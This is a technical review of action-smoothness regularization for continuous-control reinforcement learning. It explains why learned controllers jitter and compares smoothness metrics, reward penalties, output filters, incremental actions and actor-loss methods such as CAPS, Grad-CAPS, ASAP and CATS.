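# Action-smoothness regularization in continuous-control reinforcement learning and its bearing on adversarial robustness

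## Why learned controllers jitter and how smoothness is measured

Action-smoothness regularization techniques discourage a controller trained by reinforcement learning from changing its commands rapidly. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with a numerical reward for doing the task well. In continuous control, the commands are real numbers such as motor torques, joint targets or throttle settings. Controllers trained this way often complete the task while sending commands that swing back and forth many times a second, which engineers call jitter, chatter or action oscillation. In a simulator, jitter has no consequence unless the reward penalizes it. On a physical machine, it wastes power, wears out parts and sometimes makes the controller unusable.

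Smoothness is also relevant to adversarial robustness, the study of controllers whose inputs an attacker alters. If small changes in a controller's input cause only small changes in its output, an attacker should find it harder to disrupt the controller through its sensors. How far this holds depends on what "smooth" means, and researchers use the word for both a property of the controller and a property of the signal it sends.

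### The control loop and actor-critic training

At each time step t, the machine and its surroundings are in a state s_t, which for a walking robot consists of the positions and velocities of its body and joints. Sensors provide an observation o_t. In many simulated tasks the observation equals the state, but on hardware it differs because readings are noisy and some quantities are not measured. The policy, here a neural network, maps the observation to an action a_t. The actuators apply the action, the state changes, and the environment returns a reward r_t. The policy is trained to maximize the expected return, where the return is the discounted sum r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This standard formulation has no term for how much one action differs from the last.

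Most algorithms in this literature train two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The actor is the policy, π. Training uses recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′) to move Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), the reward plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. It then computes ∇_a Q, the direction in which a small change of action would raise the critic's estimate, and adjusts the actor's weights to move its output in that direction. The reward therefore affects the actor only through the critic. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), its successor TD3, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a randomized policy, all work this way. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), common in robotics, instead raises the probability of actions that did better than the average value of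 the state and limits how far each update can move the policy.

### A problem with an obvious answer

Learned controllers can jitter even on simple tasks. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout et al., 2020) demonstrates this with a one-dimensional tracking problem. The agent observes the gap between a goal and its current position, and its action moves the position directly, with no noise or inertia. The best action equals the gap, so the ideal policy is a straight line through the origin. TD3 instead learned something close to a switch, with a large positive output for positive gaps and a large negative output for negative ones. The other algorithms tested behaved similarly.

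A switch that can output only +1 or −1 cannot settle when the gap is 0.1. It sends +1, which overshoots and makes the gap −0.9, then sends −1, which returns the gap to 0.1. This cycle repeats every two steps, the fastest oscillation a sampled signal can carry. The straight line would have closed the gap in one step. Mysore and colleagues suspect that oscillation learned early in training acts as a local optimum that later updates fail to leave. When they added their smoothness penalty, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), a network of the same architecture came much closer to the line, so the architecture could represent a good answer and the problem was in training.

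### Where the jitter comes from

Learned controllers jitter partly because the reward leaves out a penalty on the action. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that responds linearly to an action between −1 and 1, with a reward that depends only on the state. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, the optimal action at each instant maximizes a quantity that is linear in the action, and a linear function on an interval peaks at one end. The optimal controller is therefore "bang-bang", meaning that it stays at one limit or the other and switches when the coefficient changes sign. A penalty proportional to |a| adds zero as a third level. A penalty proportional to a² generally removes the effect, because the quantity to maximize becomes a curve whose peak can lie inside the interval.

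The experiments on simulated benchmark tasks agree with the theory. Policies that could output any action value drifted to the extremes, and policies restricted to the two extremes generally performed about as well. On a cart-pole task whose reward does penalize effort, the trained policy used full force to swing the pole up and near-zero actions to keep it upright.

Some abrupt switching is therefore correct behaviour. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) makes the same point about swinging up a pendulum, where the optimal policy is non-smooth. But a controller that switches a few times in an episode does not jitter, and in the tracking problem the switch is clearly worse than the line. The lack of an effort penalty explains large outputs better than it explains reversals that don't help with the task.

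For those, many researchers look to the critic. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, ask how the critic's best action â(s) moves as the state changes. At the peak of Q the gradient ∇_a Q is zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to the state gives

∂â/∂s = −[∇²_aa Q]⁻¹ ∇²_sa Q

The right-hand factor is the rate at which the action gradient changes with the state. The left-hand factor is the inverse of the curvature at the peak. If the right-hand factor has size at most M and the curvature is at least μ, the best action moves by at most M/μ per unit of state. When the critic is nearly flat around its peak, this ratio is large, and a slight tilt, including one caused by estimation error, moves the peak far. In trained TD3 critics, the action gradient reversed direction between consecutive steps 25.4%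 of the time on the Pendulum task and 35.5% on Ant, a four-legged walker, but only 1.6% on Reacher, a two-joint arm.

The formula holds only where the critic has a proper interior peak. On five of the six tasks, the unregularized critics had the required curvature at just 14% to 47% of the visited states. Elsewhere, the critic's highest point can jump between steps, which no derivative can describe. *POISE* (2026), a later paper on the same theme, shows this in a slice through a TD3 critic for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The slice had several ridges, and the highest point jumped from one to another.

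A rough critic explains jitter well in TD3 but only partly in general, so Lee and colleagues seem to overstate its role when they call the critic's geometry the primary source of action instability. In the *POISE* experiments on Hopper, the executed action under plain TD3 had a correlation of only 0.62 with the critic's best action. CAPS, which changes only the actor, cut the measured jitter by about a third while leaving the critic's ridges nearly unchanged. Jitter in PPO is even harder to explain this way because PPO's actor never follows ∇_a Q, yet Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured more jitter from unregularized PPO than from unregularized SAC on Walker, a two-legged robot.

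The control rate matters as well. Mysore and colleagues found that networks acting much faster than the dynamics of the machine appeared more prone to non-smooth behaviour. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, supply a mathematical reason for methods that rely on Q. If the controller holds each action for a time δt, the choice of a single action affects the return only by an amount of order δt:

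Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

where V(s) is the value of the state under the policy. Going from 10 decisions a second to 50 shrinks the differences between actions to roughly a fifth, and the critic's approximation error need not shrink with them. Once the error is larger than the differences, it decides which action ranks highest. Tallec and colleagues demonstrated failing performance at small time steps and did not measure jitter, so the last step is an inference. It is a natural one: if the gradient consists mostly of error, nothing in it pulls the actor toward similar actions in successive states. A heavy machine also averages out fast alternation, so the return barely registers it.

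Sensor noise may also cause jitter. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) lists noise from partial observation and random sampling as a possible cause, along with the difficulty of function approximation with many inputs. Unlike the other causes, noise continues to act after training, and its effect on the action depends on how sharply the policy responds to changes in its input.

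### Steepness, and two kinds of smoothness

The policy Jacobian J(o) = ∂π/∂o is the matrix of these slopes, with a row for each action component and a column for each observation component. Each entry is the rate at which that action component changes with that observation component. The norm ‖J‖ is the largest change in the action per unit change in the observation, over all directions.

The Lipschitz constant describes steepness over a region instead of at a point. It is the smallest number K for which

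‖π(o₁) − π(o₂)‖ ≤ K ‖o₁ − o₂‖

for every pair of observations. The global constant covers all pairs; a local constant covers only pairs within a small region. In the tracking problem the straight line has K = 1 everywhere. An ideal switch has no finite global constant, because two gaps on either side of zero, however close together, receive outputs that differ by 2. Yet its local constant anywhere away from zero is 0. One steep place fixes the global figure even if the machine never goes there, which is why *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) treats local constants as a way to ease the trade-off between smoothness and expressiveness.

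Ahn and colleagues use the Jacobian to separate two sources of change in the action. Write the observation as the true state plus noise, o = s + ε. The chain rule gives

da/dt = J ds/dt + J dε/dt

The first term comes from the machine's motion and the second from the noise. Temporal smoothness means that the policy's output changes little along the path the state actually takes, which keeps the first term small. Spatial smoothness means that the output changes little when the input shifts slightly in any direction, so ‖J‖ is small. The second term is then limited whatever direction the noise takes, because its size is at most ‖J‖ ‖dε/dt‖.

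For example, suppose a policy has one action and two observed quantities, with J = (0.1, 5). If the state moves along the first quantity at rate 1 and noise disturbs the second at rate 0.2, motion changes the action at a rate of 0.1 and noise changes it at a rate of 1.0. This policy looks very smooth in a simulator with exact observations, but with a noisy sensor most of the change in its action is jitter.

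Spatial smoothness implies temporal smoothness, but not the reverse, because spatial smoothness covers every direction in state space, including the one in which the state is moving. However, making the policy less sensitive to the state in every direction can also remove reactions that the task needs.

A policy whose output changes only gradually with the state can still produce oscillating actions. The term J ds/dt depends on how fast the state changes, so if the machine is swinging, the actions will swing too. For this reason, *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* distinguishes smoothness of the policy from smoothness of the action sequence and argues that constraining the policy cannot guarantee smooth actions. Action smoothness therefore has to be measured from the commands themselves.

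### Scoring the signal

Earlier work on drones looked for outlying peaks in the frequency spectrum of the control signal. Mysore and colleagues found that neural networks often spread their activity across the whole spectrum, with no distinct peak to report, and proposed a weighted sum over all frequencies:

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i

Here f_s is the sampling frequency, M_i is the amplitude of the component at frequency f_i, and the sum runs over the n Fourier components up to half the sampling frequency. A lower score means a smoother signal. For example, a one-second recording at 100 Hz gives n = 50, so the factor in front of the sum is 2/(50 × 100) = 0.0004. A component of unit amplitude then scores 0.0004 × 40 = 0.016 at 40 Hz but only 0.002 at 5 Hz, so the slower component would need eight times the amplitude to get the same score.

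A simpler measure is the mean squared action difference, the average of ‖a_{t+1} − a_t‖². It needs no Fourier transform, and Ahn and colleagues use the expected value of this quantity as a training penalty, while scoring the results with Sm. Roboticists also speak of jerk, the third time derivative of position. These measures weight frequency very differently, as the same two oscillations show when a joint follows the command exactly:

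| Measure | 5 Hz | 40 Hz | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score Sm | 0.002 | 0.016 | 8 |
| Mean squared action difference | 0.049 | 1.81 | 37 |
| Peak jerk (position units per s³) | 3.1 × 10⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 512 |

The squared difference also grows with the square of the amplitude, so a few large jumps can dominate it. How jerk relates to the action depends on what the action commands. Jerk is the third derivative of the action if the action is a position target that the joint tracks perfectly, but it is proportional to the first derivative if the action is a force on a free mass. Because jerk describes the body's motion, it can stay low while the motor receives a rough signal that inertia filters out. *Athena-WBC* (2026), on whole-body control of humanoid robots, uses another frequency measure, the high-frequency action-energy ratio, and compares controllers on the same motion clip.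 On 4,309 of 4,319 clips, the version trained without smoothness terms had a higher ratio than the reference controller.

These smoothness scores mean little without the return, because a controller that sends one constant command gets a perfect score and may do nothing useful.

Sm scores also can't be compared across tasks, as Mysore and colleagues warned when they introduced the metric. The score scales with the units of the action, and tasks differ in how much fast correction they require. In the *POISE* experiments, plain TD3 scored 0.051 on Reacher and 2.645 on Hopper, but this does not mean that the Hopper controller is fifty times worse.

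Even on a single task, scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers normalize the sum differently. With the formula in *POISE*, the 40 Hz component above scores 0.4 instead of 0.016. Doubling the length of the recording doubles n in the 2020 formula and so halves that score, but it leaves the *POISE* score unchanged. Unregularized SAC on Pendulum therefore scores 0.00932 in the 2020 paper and 0.510 in *POISE*, while Ahn and colleagues, who tuned the base algorithm differently, report 0.984. The safe comparison is between methods on the same task in the same set of experiments.

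## Reward penalties, output filters and incremental actions

Older methods of reducing jitter, all still in use, leave the policy's training loss unchanged. Engineers subtract a penalty from the reward when the action changes quickly, filter the commands before they reach the actuators, or have the policy output only a change to the current command.

### The action-rate penalty

The usual penalty subtracts the squared change of action from the task reward:

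r′_t = r_t − λ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

Roboticists call a penalty on the change between consecutive actions an action-rate term, scaled by the weight λ. Because the reward now depends on the previous action, the policy and the critic both need a_{t−1} as an input. Otherwise the same state and action would earn different rewards depending on a previous action that neither can observe.

Penalties on action changes are still standard in legged-robot training. *Athena-WBC* notes that many humanoid pipelines penalize action rate alongside torque and joint acceleration. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which trains a legged robot with an arm, also describes the penalty as the usual choice but replaces it with a bonus. Each joint contributes an amount proportional to exp(−|a_t − a_{t−1}|/σ), averaged separately over the legs and the arm so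 that the number of joints does not affect the total.

The squared penalty is negligible for a tremor of 0.01 and heavy for large jumps. The bonus falls fastest near zero, so it discourages small tremors, but it hardly decreases further once a jump exceeds a few multiples of σ. With a penalty, a robot that falls early and ends the episode accumulates less penalty than one that keeps walking. A bonus removes this incentive to fall.

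Smoothness penalties in the reward can make a robot less capable. *Athena-WBC* compared humanoid controllers trained with and without effort and smoothness penalties. Without them, the success rate rose from 98.18% to 99.46% on held-out motion clips and from 91.81% to 95.33% on a harder set. However, the mean squared action difference also rose from 0.54 to 1.46, and the high-frequency share of the action signal's power rose from 0.9% to 6.3%. The researchers considered the unpenalized controller unfit for deployment. They removed both kinds of penalty together, so the smoothness terms may account for only part of the lost success.

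### Why the penalty is hard to tune

De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*, point out that a reward penalty reaches the policy indirectly. The action a_t appears in two penalties, one for the change from a_{t−1} and one for the change to a_{t+1}. Both are simple formulas that could be differentiated exactly. But TD3's actor learns only through the critic, so the critic must first learn the two penalties from sampled transitions, along with everything else that affects the return, and it may not represent them accurately. If an inaccurate critic causes the jitter, the correction relies on the same inaccurate gradient.

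The reward penalty affects the policy more directly in PPO, because PPO uses the rewards actually collected in its estimate of how well an action did. This may be one reason the penalty has lasted in robotics, where PPO is common.

The right weight also depends on the size of the task reward, the units of the action and the control rate. Doubling the rate halves the change per step of a slow movement and so quarters its penalty per step, but a command that alternates at every step incurs the same penalty per step as before. A weight that works on one robot at one rate is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another robot.

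De Cooman and colleagues tested different weights on a simulated three-lane highway, where the controller had to drive fast, keep right and avoid other cars. Raising the weight of the reward penalty made TD3's actions smoother, but driving performance soon deteriorated. A smoothness term in the actor's loss gave smoother actions without this deterioration over the range of weights they tried. The difference may be partly because the loss term stayed off for the first third of training, while the controller learned to drive. They accept that a reward penalty may be enough for the simplest tasks.

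Changing the shape of the penalty can make training less sensitive to the reward settings. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a quadrotor to pick up and deliver objects with a hook, and reports that with a threshold-based reward, training converged more steadily in simulation and depended less on those settings.

A penalty can fail more seriously when the task reward is sparse, meaning that the agent rarely receives it. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* tests a reward penalty of 0.05 per action switch on simulated drivers that choose from a short list of actions, such as changing lane or braking. The penalty reduced switching on a two-way road for all three algorithms. At an intersection, where the reward is sparse, the paper calls the result "counterproductive". The paper conjectures that the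 penalty disturbed the reward structure and led the policies to a poor local optimum.

That conjecture doesn't explain much, because if a steady penalty outweighed a rare reward, the obvious local optimum would be to repeat one action forever, which involves no switching. The finding also comes from a single experiment with discrete actions, so it is a reason to check for the effect in continuous control but only weak evidence that it occurs there.

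### Penalizing higher-order changes

The action-rate term charges for any movement of the command, including a steady and useful one. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with penalties on the second and third differences of the action:

second order: λ‖a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}‖²

third order: λ‖a_t − 3a_{t−1} + 3a_{t−2} − a_{t−3}‖²

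These correspond to acceleration and jerk if the action is treated as a position. They need a longer memory, so the policy received the last three actions as extra inputs. A few simple signals show what each order charges for, before multiplying by λ:

| Command signal | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady ramp of 0.1 per step, cost per step | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Single jump of size 1, total cost | 1 | 2 | 6 |
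| Alternation between +1 and −1, cost per step | 4 | 16 | 64 |

Higher-order smoothness penalties do not penalize steady changes in the action, but they penalize rapid alternation far more than lower-order penalties do. They also penalize a single clean jump more, even though a jump is sometimes the correct action.

Ahmed and colleagues trained PPO on four simulated tasks for a million steps each, with five random seeds and λ = 0.1 throughout. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and LunarLander is a spacecraft that must land gently. Each cell gives the mean reward and its standard deviation, then the standard deviation of the action's jerk, where lower values mean smoother actions.

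| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1052 ± 146; 6.81 | 1977 ± 629; 8.01 | −6 ± 2; 0.158 | 204 ± 90; 2.52 |
| First order | 990 ± 222; 2.81 | 1711 ± 649; 2.57 | −4 ± 1; 0.144 | 102 ± 125; 2.22 |
| Second order | 937 ± 36; 1.73 | 1577 ± 947; 2.83 | −5 ± 2; 0.143 | 185 ± 103; 1.50 |
| Third order | 725 ± 70; 1.44 | 1379 ± 845; 1.82 | −5 ± 2; 0.097 | 230 ± 68; 1.05 |

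The third-order penalty gave the lowest jerk on every task, with reductions of 39% to 79%. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that it offers the best trade-off between smoothness and performance, with a modest loss of performance in some environments. The results support this on LunarLander and Reacher. On HalfCheetah, the third-order penalty reduced reward by 31%, while the ordinary first-order penalty reduced jerk by 59% and reward by 6%. Hopper shows a similar pattern with much noisier rewards, although the second-order penalty produced slightly rougher actions than the first-order one.

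The comparison also favours the third-order penalty in two ways. Ahmed and colleagues scored smoothness by jerk, the quantity that this penalty targets. They also used the same λ for every order to compare the orders directly, but this does not make the penalties equally strong. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for full alternation is 0.4 per step at first order and 6.4 at third order. The experiment cannot rule out that a first-order penalty with a larger weight would have done as well. A fair test would tune each weight separately and compare the rewards at equal smoothness.

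Ahmed and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated two-zone building, using equations fitted to data from a real one. The controller set temperatures and air damper positions and was rewarded for comfort and low energy use. Smooth control cut equipment switching by 60%. Starting a heating or cooling unit takes more power than running it steadily, and repeated starts wear it out. They did not measure the energy saving but inferred it from earlier work on such equipment.

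### Filtering the output

A filter leaves the reward alone and smooths the commands themselves. The exponential moving average, for example, sends

u_t = βu_{t−1} + (1 − β)a_t

where a_t is the policy's output and u_t is the command that reaches the actuator. With β = 0.8, the filter cuts a step-by-step alternation to a ninth of its size. It also delays slow signals by β/(1 − β) = 4 steps, or 80 milliseconds at 50 Hz. A finite-impulse-response (FIR) filter takes a weighted average of the last n outputs, and with equal weights it delays them by (n − 1)/2 steps. A median filter sends the middle value of the last few outputs, which removes isolated spikes but also responds late to a real change.

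In a feedback loop, this delay can cause oscillation of its own. Take the one-dimensional tracking problem again, where the ideal policy outputs the gap and closes it in one step. If an engineer adds the moving average with β = 0.8 after training, the gap e_t follows

e_{t+1} = 1.6e_t − 0.8e_{t−1}

Starting at 1, the gap to the goal falls to 0.8, 0.48, 0.13, −0.18, −0.39 and −0.48 over successive steps, then begins to rise. The position overshoots the goal by almost half the original distance and then oscillates around it with shrinking amplitude. The filter causes this oscillation, even though the policy itself is smooth.

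Mysore and colleagues ran such a test on the same problem by adding filters to a well-trained neural controller. They had tuned the filters to work well with a PID controller, the standard hand-tuned controller in industry. Median and moving-average filters led to overshoot and oscillation, and an FIR filter led to a complete loss of control. They suggest that the network had overfitted to the unfiltered dynamics and overcompensated when the response changed. But the calculation above shows that even the ideal policy can overshoot behind a filter, so overfitting is not needed to explain the milder failures. Because they tuned the filters for a different controller, the test shows the risk of adding a standard filter to a finished policy but does not show that every filter would fail.

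Training with the filter in place can violate the Markov property, the assumption in reinforcement learning that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what happens next. This happens when the filter's memory is hidden from the policy, because the same observation and output then produce different movements depending on u_{t−1}. In preliminary trials, Mysore and colleagues found that training with a hidden filter could fail completely.

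Adding the history to the policy's input restores the Markov property. Using both the filter and the history, the researchers had some success on simple tasks but could not train a controller for their drone. They attribute this to the drone's more complex dynamics and note that a longer input also makes learning harder. Later designs build the filter into the network.

A policy that observes the filter's state can learn to cancel the filter. In the tracking problem, the output a_t = (e_t − 0.8u_{t−1})/0.2 makes the filtered command equal to the gap e_t. From rest, this requires an output five times as large as the gap, so output limits restrict how much the policy can cancel. Without such limits or a penalty on the output, the filter itself does not encourage the policy to produce smooth commands.

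*Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* presents a more successful method for discrete actions, which cannot be meaningfully averaged. Its controller repeats the last action with probability μ and otherwise draws a new one from the ordinary policy. A second network computes μ from the state and the last action, and both networks train together. The controller works like a filter whose strength varies with the situation and whose memory, the last action, is an input to the second network. Across four driving tasks and four Atari games, it switched actions less often than the standard algorithms and earned comparable returns. Forcing μ to stay above a high minimum reduced switching further but lowered the return, which suggests that much of the benefit came from letting the controller change its action quickly when it had to. The paper left the extension to continuous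 actions for future work.

### Letting the policy output only changes

In the incremental scheme, which De Cooman and colleagues call derivative control, the policy's output is a change Δ_t, and an integrator adds it to the current command:

u_t = u_{t−1} + Δ_t, with |Δ_t| ≤ d

The command can then never move by more than d in one step. Neither a reward penalty nor a moving average of unbounded outputs provides such a limit. The limit holds for every observation, however noisy or wrong, because it depends only on the arithmetic applied to the network's output.

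The limit restricts the size of each change but not its direction. A policy that alternates between increments of +d and −d still makes the command flicker at the highest possible frequency, but only between two values d apart. With an action range of −1 to 1 and d = 0.1, the flicker is a twentieth of the largest possible size without the limit. This may well happen if the reward does not penalize the increments, because the argument for bang-bang control then applies to them too.

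Incremental actions slow the controller's response. With the same numbers, a full reversal from −1 to 1 takes 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds at 50 Hz. That may be too slow to catch a stumbling robot, and correcting a large mistaken command can take just as long. Raising d shortens the reversal but weakens the guarantee in the same proportion.

The integrator also makes control harder to learn, because the policy now needs the current command as an input. In the tracking problem, suppose the policy observes only the gap and outputs Δ_t = e_t. Starting from 1, the gap then runs 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and repeats indefinitely. Multiplying the output by a constant never makes these swings die out. If the policy also observes u_{t−1}, it can output e_t − u_{t−1} and close the gap in one step, provided d allows it.

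Incremental control simplifies the penalty. Since Δ_t = u_t − u_{t−1}, the action-rate term becomes λ‖Δ_t‖², which penalizes only the size of the current output, so the critic no longer has to relate one action to the next. De Cooman and colleagues cite a racing controller that combined increments with a term that kept them small. This term was applied directly to the policy's output rather than through the reward.

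## Penalizing the change between consecutive actions

In CAPS, Mysore and colleagues put the smoothness penalty directly in the actor's training objective, so it does not have to pass through the critic as a reward penalty does in TD3 and SAC. The actor maximizes

J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

where J is the objective of the base algorithm and the weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the two penalties. The temporal term is the distance between the policy's outputs at two consecutive states:

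L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

The spatial term L_S uses the same distance measure to compare the outputs for a state and for a randomly shifted copy of it. The critic still trains on the ordinary reward.

### One policy update

In TD3, an update begins with a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the replay buffer, the store of recorded experience. The training program passes s and s′ through the current actor to obtain π(s) and π(s′). With the temporal term alone, it then averages

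Q(s, π(s)) − λ_T ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖

over the batch and differentiates the result with respect to the actor's weights. The gradient of the first part flows through the critic into π(s). The gradient of the second part flows straight into both outputs and moves them toward each other.

The penalty uses only pairs of successive states, which the buffer already holds. Exploration noise in the recorded action a therefore has no direct effect on it. An action-rate term in the reward requires the policy to take the previous action as an input, but this penalty does not.

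The update treats the recorded states as fixed and passes no gradient through them, although a different action in s would have led to a different s′. The temporal term therefore makes the policy respond less to a given change of state, but it does not teach the policy to steer the machine along a path that needs less correction. A reward penalty can teach this, because the return includes the penalties for later action changes. The recorded step from s to s′ may also be out of date, since an earlier policy produced it and the current policy might never make it.

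CAPS penalizes the Euclidean distance between consecutive actions, and several later methods penalize the square of that distance. The gradient of the unsquared distance has the same size for a gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 1, so the penalty still acts on small changes. The gradient of the squared distance is a hundred times smaller at a gap of 0.01 than at a gap of 1.

### Ramps and zigzags

Like the action-rate term, the temporal term penalizes steady, useful movement. A ramp of commands (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and a zigzag (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1) each contain three changes of size 0.1, so L_T adds up to 0.3 for both. The second differences are 0 and 0 for the ramp, but −0.2 and 0.2 for the zigzag. Reward penalties on second differences use this distinction, and Grad-CAPS applies it in the actor's loss.

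Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, define the basic Grad-CAPS loss as

L = ‖(a_t − a_{t−1}) − (a_{t+1} − a_t)‖

where each a is the policy's output at a recorded state. The loss needs three consecutive states instead of two, so an ordinary replay buffer has to store an extra state with each transition.

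A policy can still lower this loss by moving less. If every change of action is at most K/2, the second difference is at most K by the triangle inequality, even if the actions zigzag. To remove this shortcut, Lee, Cao and colleagues divide the loss by the net displacement δ = a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}. Halving every action then halves both the numerator and the denominator, so the policy can reduce the ratio only by changing the shape of the movement.

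The ratio breaks down when the action returns to where it was two steps before, because δ is then zero. Grad-CAPS therefore multiplies the second difference by tanh(‖1/(δ + ε)‖), where ε is a small constant and tanh keeps the factor below 1. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, use a similar term in their method, ASAP, alongside a spatial term of their own:

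L_T = ‖(a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}) / (tanh(a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}) + ε)‖²

They describe this as the Grad-CAPS loss, adopted directly, but their version moves the tanh into the denominator, which changes the penalty a great deal. The table applies the published formulas to a single action with ε close to zero. The CAPS column adds the sizes of the two changes in action.

| Two successive changes | CAPS | Plain ratio | Grad-CAPS with tanh | ASAP |
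|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10, +0.10 (steady ramp) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.15, +0.10 (uneven ramp) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| +0.15, −0.10 (reversal) | 0.25 | 5 | 0.25 | 25 |
| +0.03, −0.02 (small reversal) | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 25 |

Placing the tanh outside removes most of the normalization at ordinary action scales. For actions between −1 and 1, δ is at most 2, so the factor stays between 0.46 and 1, and it exceeds 0.96 whenever δ is below 0.5. The loss is then almost the plain second difference, so a policy can again reduce it by moving less, and a small tremor receives the same penalty as a slightly uneven turn.

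The ASAP version keeps the normalization but can become extremely large. For the sequence 0, 0.1, 0, the displacement is zero, and with ε = 0.01 the penalty is 400. In a later comparison of smoothing methods, the weight on the temporal term was 1.0 for Grad-CAPS and between 0.005 and 0.1 for ASAP. ASAP's weights may be smaller because its penalty can grow so large.

Lee, Cao and colleagues first tested Grad-CAPS on a task where an SAC agent had to predict the next point of a wave. On a cosine wave, the average reward was −16.6 for plain SAC, −20.7 with the CAPS temporal term and −14.2 with Grad-CAPS. The agent trained with CAPS changed its actions the least but flattened the wave. As the regularization weight varied from 0.05 to 3.0, Grad-CAPS tracked the wave about equally well throughout, while CAPS zigzagged at low weights and lost the wave's shape at high ones.

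The results on simulated robots are less clear. On HalfCheetah, the CAPS term reduced SAC's reward from 13,060 to 10,126, while Grad-CAPS kept it at 13,092. However, Grad-CAPS reduced the average change of action by only 10%, against 39% for CAPS, so part of its advantage came from smoothing less. The comparison is fairer on Humanoid, where the reductions were similar (34% and 39%) and Grad-CAPS earned 8,014 against 7,076 for CAPS. The average change of action also favours CAPS as a measure of smoothness, because CAPS penalizes that quantity while Grad-CAPS permits steady movement.

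Kwak and Hwang compared the first-order and second-order terms in PPO without any spatial penalty. Replacing the first-order CAPS term with the second-order term lowered the smoothness score from 0.371 to 0.241 on Hopper and from 0.872 to 0.541 on Walker. The return was unchanged on Hopper and higher on Walker, although it varied widely between runs. When they added ASAP's spatial term, the second-order term's advantage on Walker shrank from 38% to 11%. They report only one configuration of each term, so it is unclear whether a larger weight on the first-order term would have closed the gap.

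### How a temporal penalty affects other states

Mysore and colleagues expected a temporal penalty to be enough in a well-modelled simulator and added the spatial term to handle the noise and modelling errors of real hardware. Their drone tests supported this. With the temporal term alone, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) rose from 0.000056 in simulation to 0.0011 in flight, compared with 0.00016 in flight with both terms. However, the drone tracked the pilot's commands best with the temporal term alone, with a mean error of 7.8 degrees per second, against 9.3 with both terms and 14.9 with the spatial term alone.

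Later methods generally kept a spatial penalty too, but Ahn and colleagues dispute the need for it. Their method, Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness (CATS), returns to the squared first difference, and they prove that this penalty also limits how much actions differ between certain non-consecutive states.

Suppose that two current states, u and v, can both lead to the next state s′. The penalty moves π(u) toward π(s′) and, in other updates, π(v) toward π(s′). The actions in u and v therefore become more alike, even though no term in the loss compares them. To make this precise, Ahn and colleagues define

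L_T = E ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖²

where E denotes the average over the transitions that the policy produces, and

L_S = E ‖π(u) − π(v)‖²

where u and v are two independent draws from the current states that lead to the same s′. This L_S measures an effect of the temporal penalty and is different from the CAPS spatial term. For a randomized policy, π here means the average action. The theorem is that L_S ≤ 2L_T, and the proof takes four steps:

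1. Group the transitions by their next state. For one s′, the temporal penalty is the average of ‖π(u) − π(s′)‖² over the current states u that lead to it.
2. Let m be the average of π(u) over those states. The average squared distance from any fixed point equals the spread around the mean plus the squared distance from the mean to that point, so E‖π(u) − π(s′)‖² = E‖π(u) − m‖² + ‖m − π(s′)‖².
3. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the spread around their mean, so E‖π(u) − π(v)‖² = 2E‖π(u) − m‖².
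4. Substitute the third step into the second and average over all next states. This gives L_T = ½L_S + E‖m − π(s′)‖². The last term cannot be negative, so L_S is at most 2L_T.

For example, suppose two equally likely current states have actions 0.4 and 0.6 and lead to the same next state, where the action is 0.5. Then L_T = 0.01. Two independent draws pick different states half the time, so L_S is half of 0.2², or 0.02, which equals the limit. If the next action is 0.8 instead, L_T rises to 0.10 and L_S stays at 0.02.

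The theorem covers only pairs of states that share a next state, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that this does not by itself imply spatial smoothness. They assume that nearby states often have overlapping possible next states. In a simulator without randomness, a deterministic policy may reach each next state from only one current state. Then u and v are always the same state and L_S is zero, so the theorem holds but does not limit how much the policy's actions differ between distinct states.

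Random exploration creates some overlap, but possibly in only a few directions. Suppose the simulator has no other randomness and each action can lead to a given next state from only one starting state. The possible starting states then vary only with the action. Hopper has 3 action components and 11 observed quantities, so the exact guarantee would not cover most directions.

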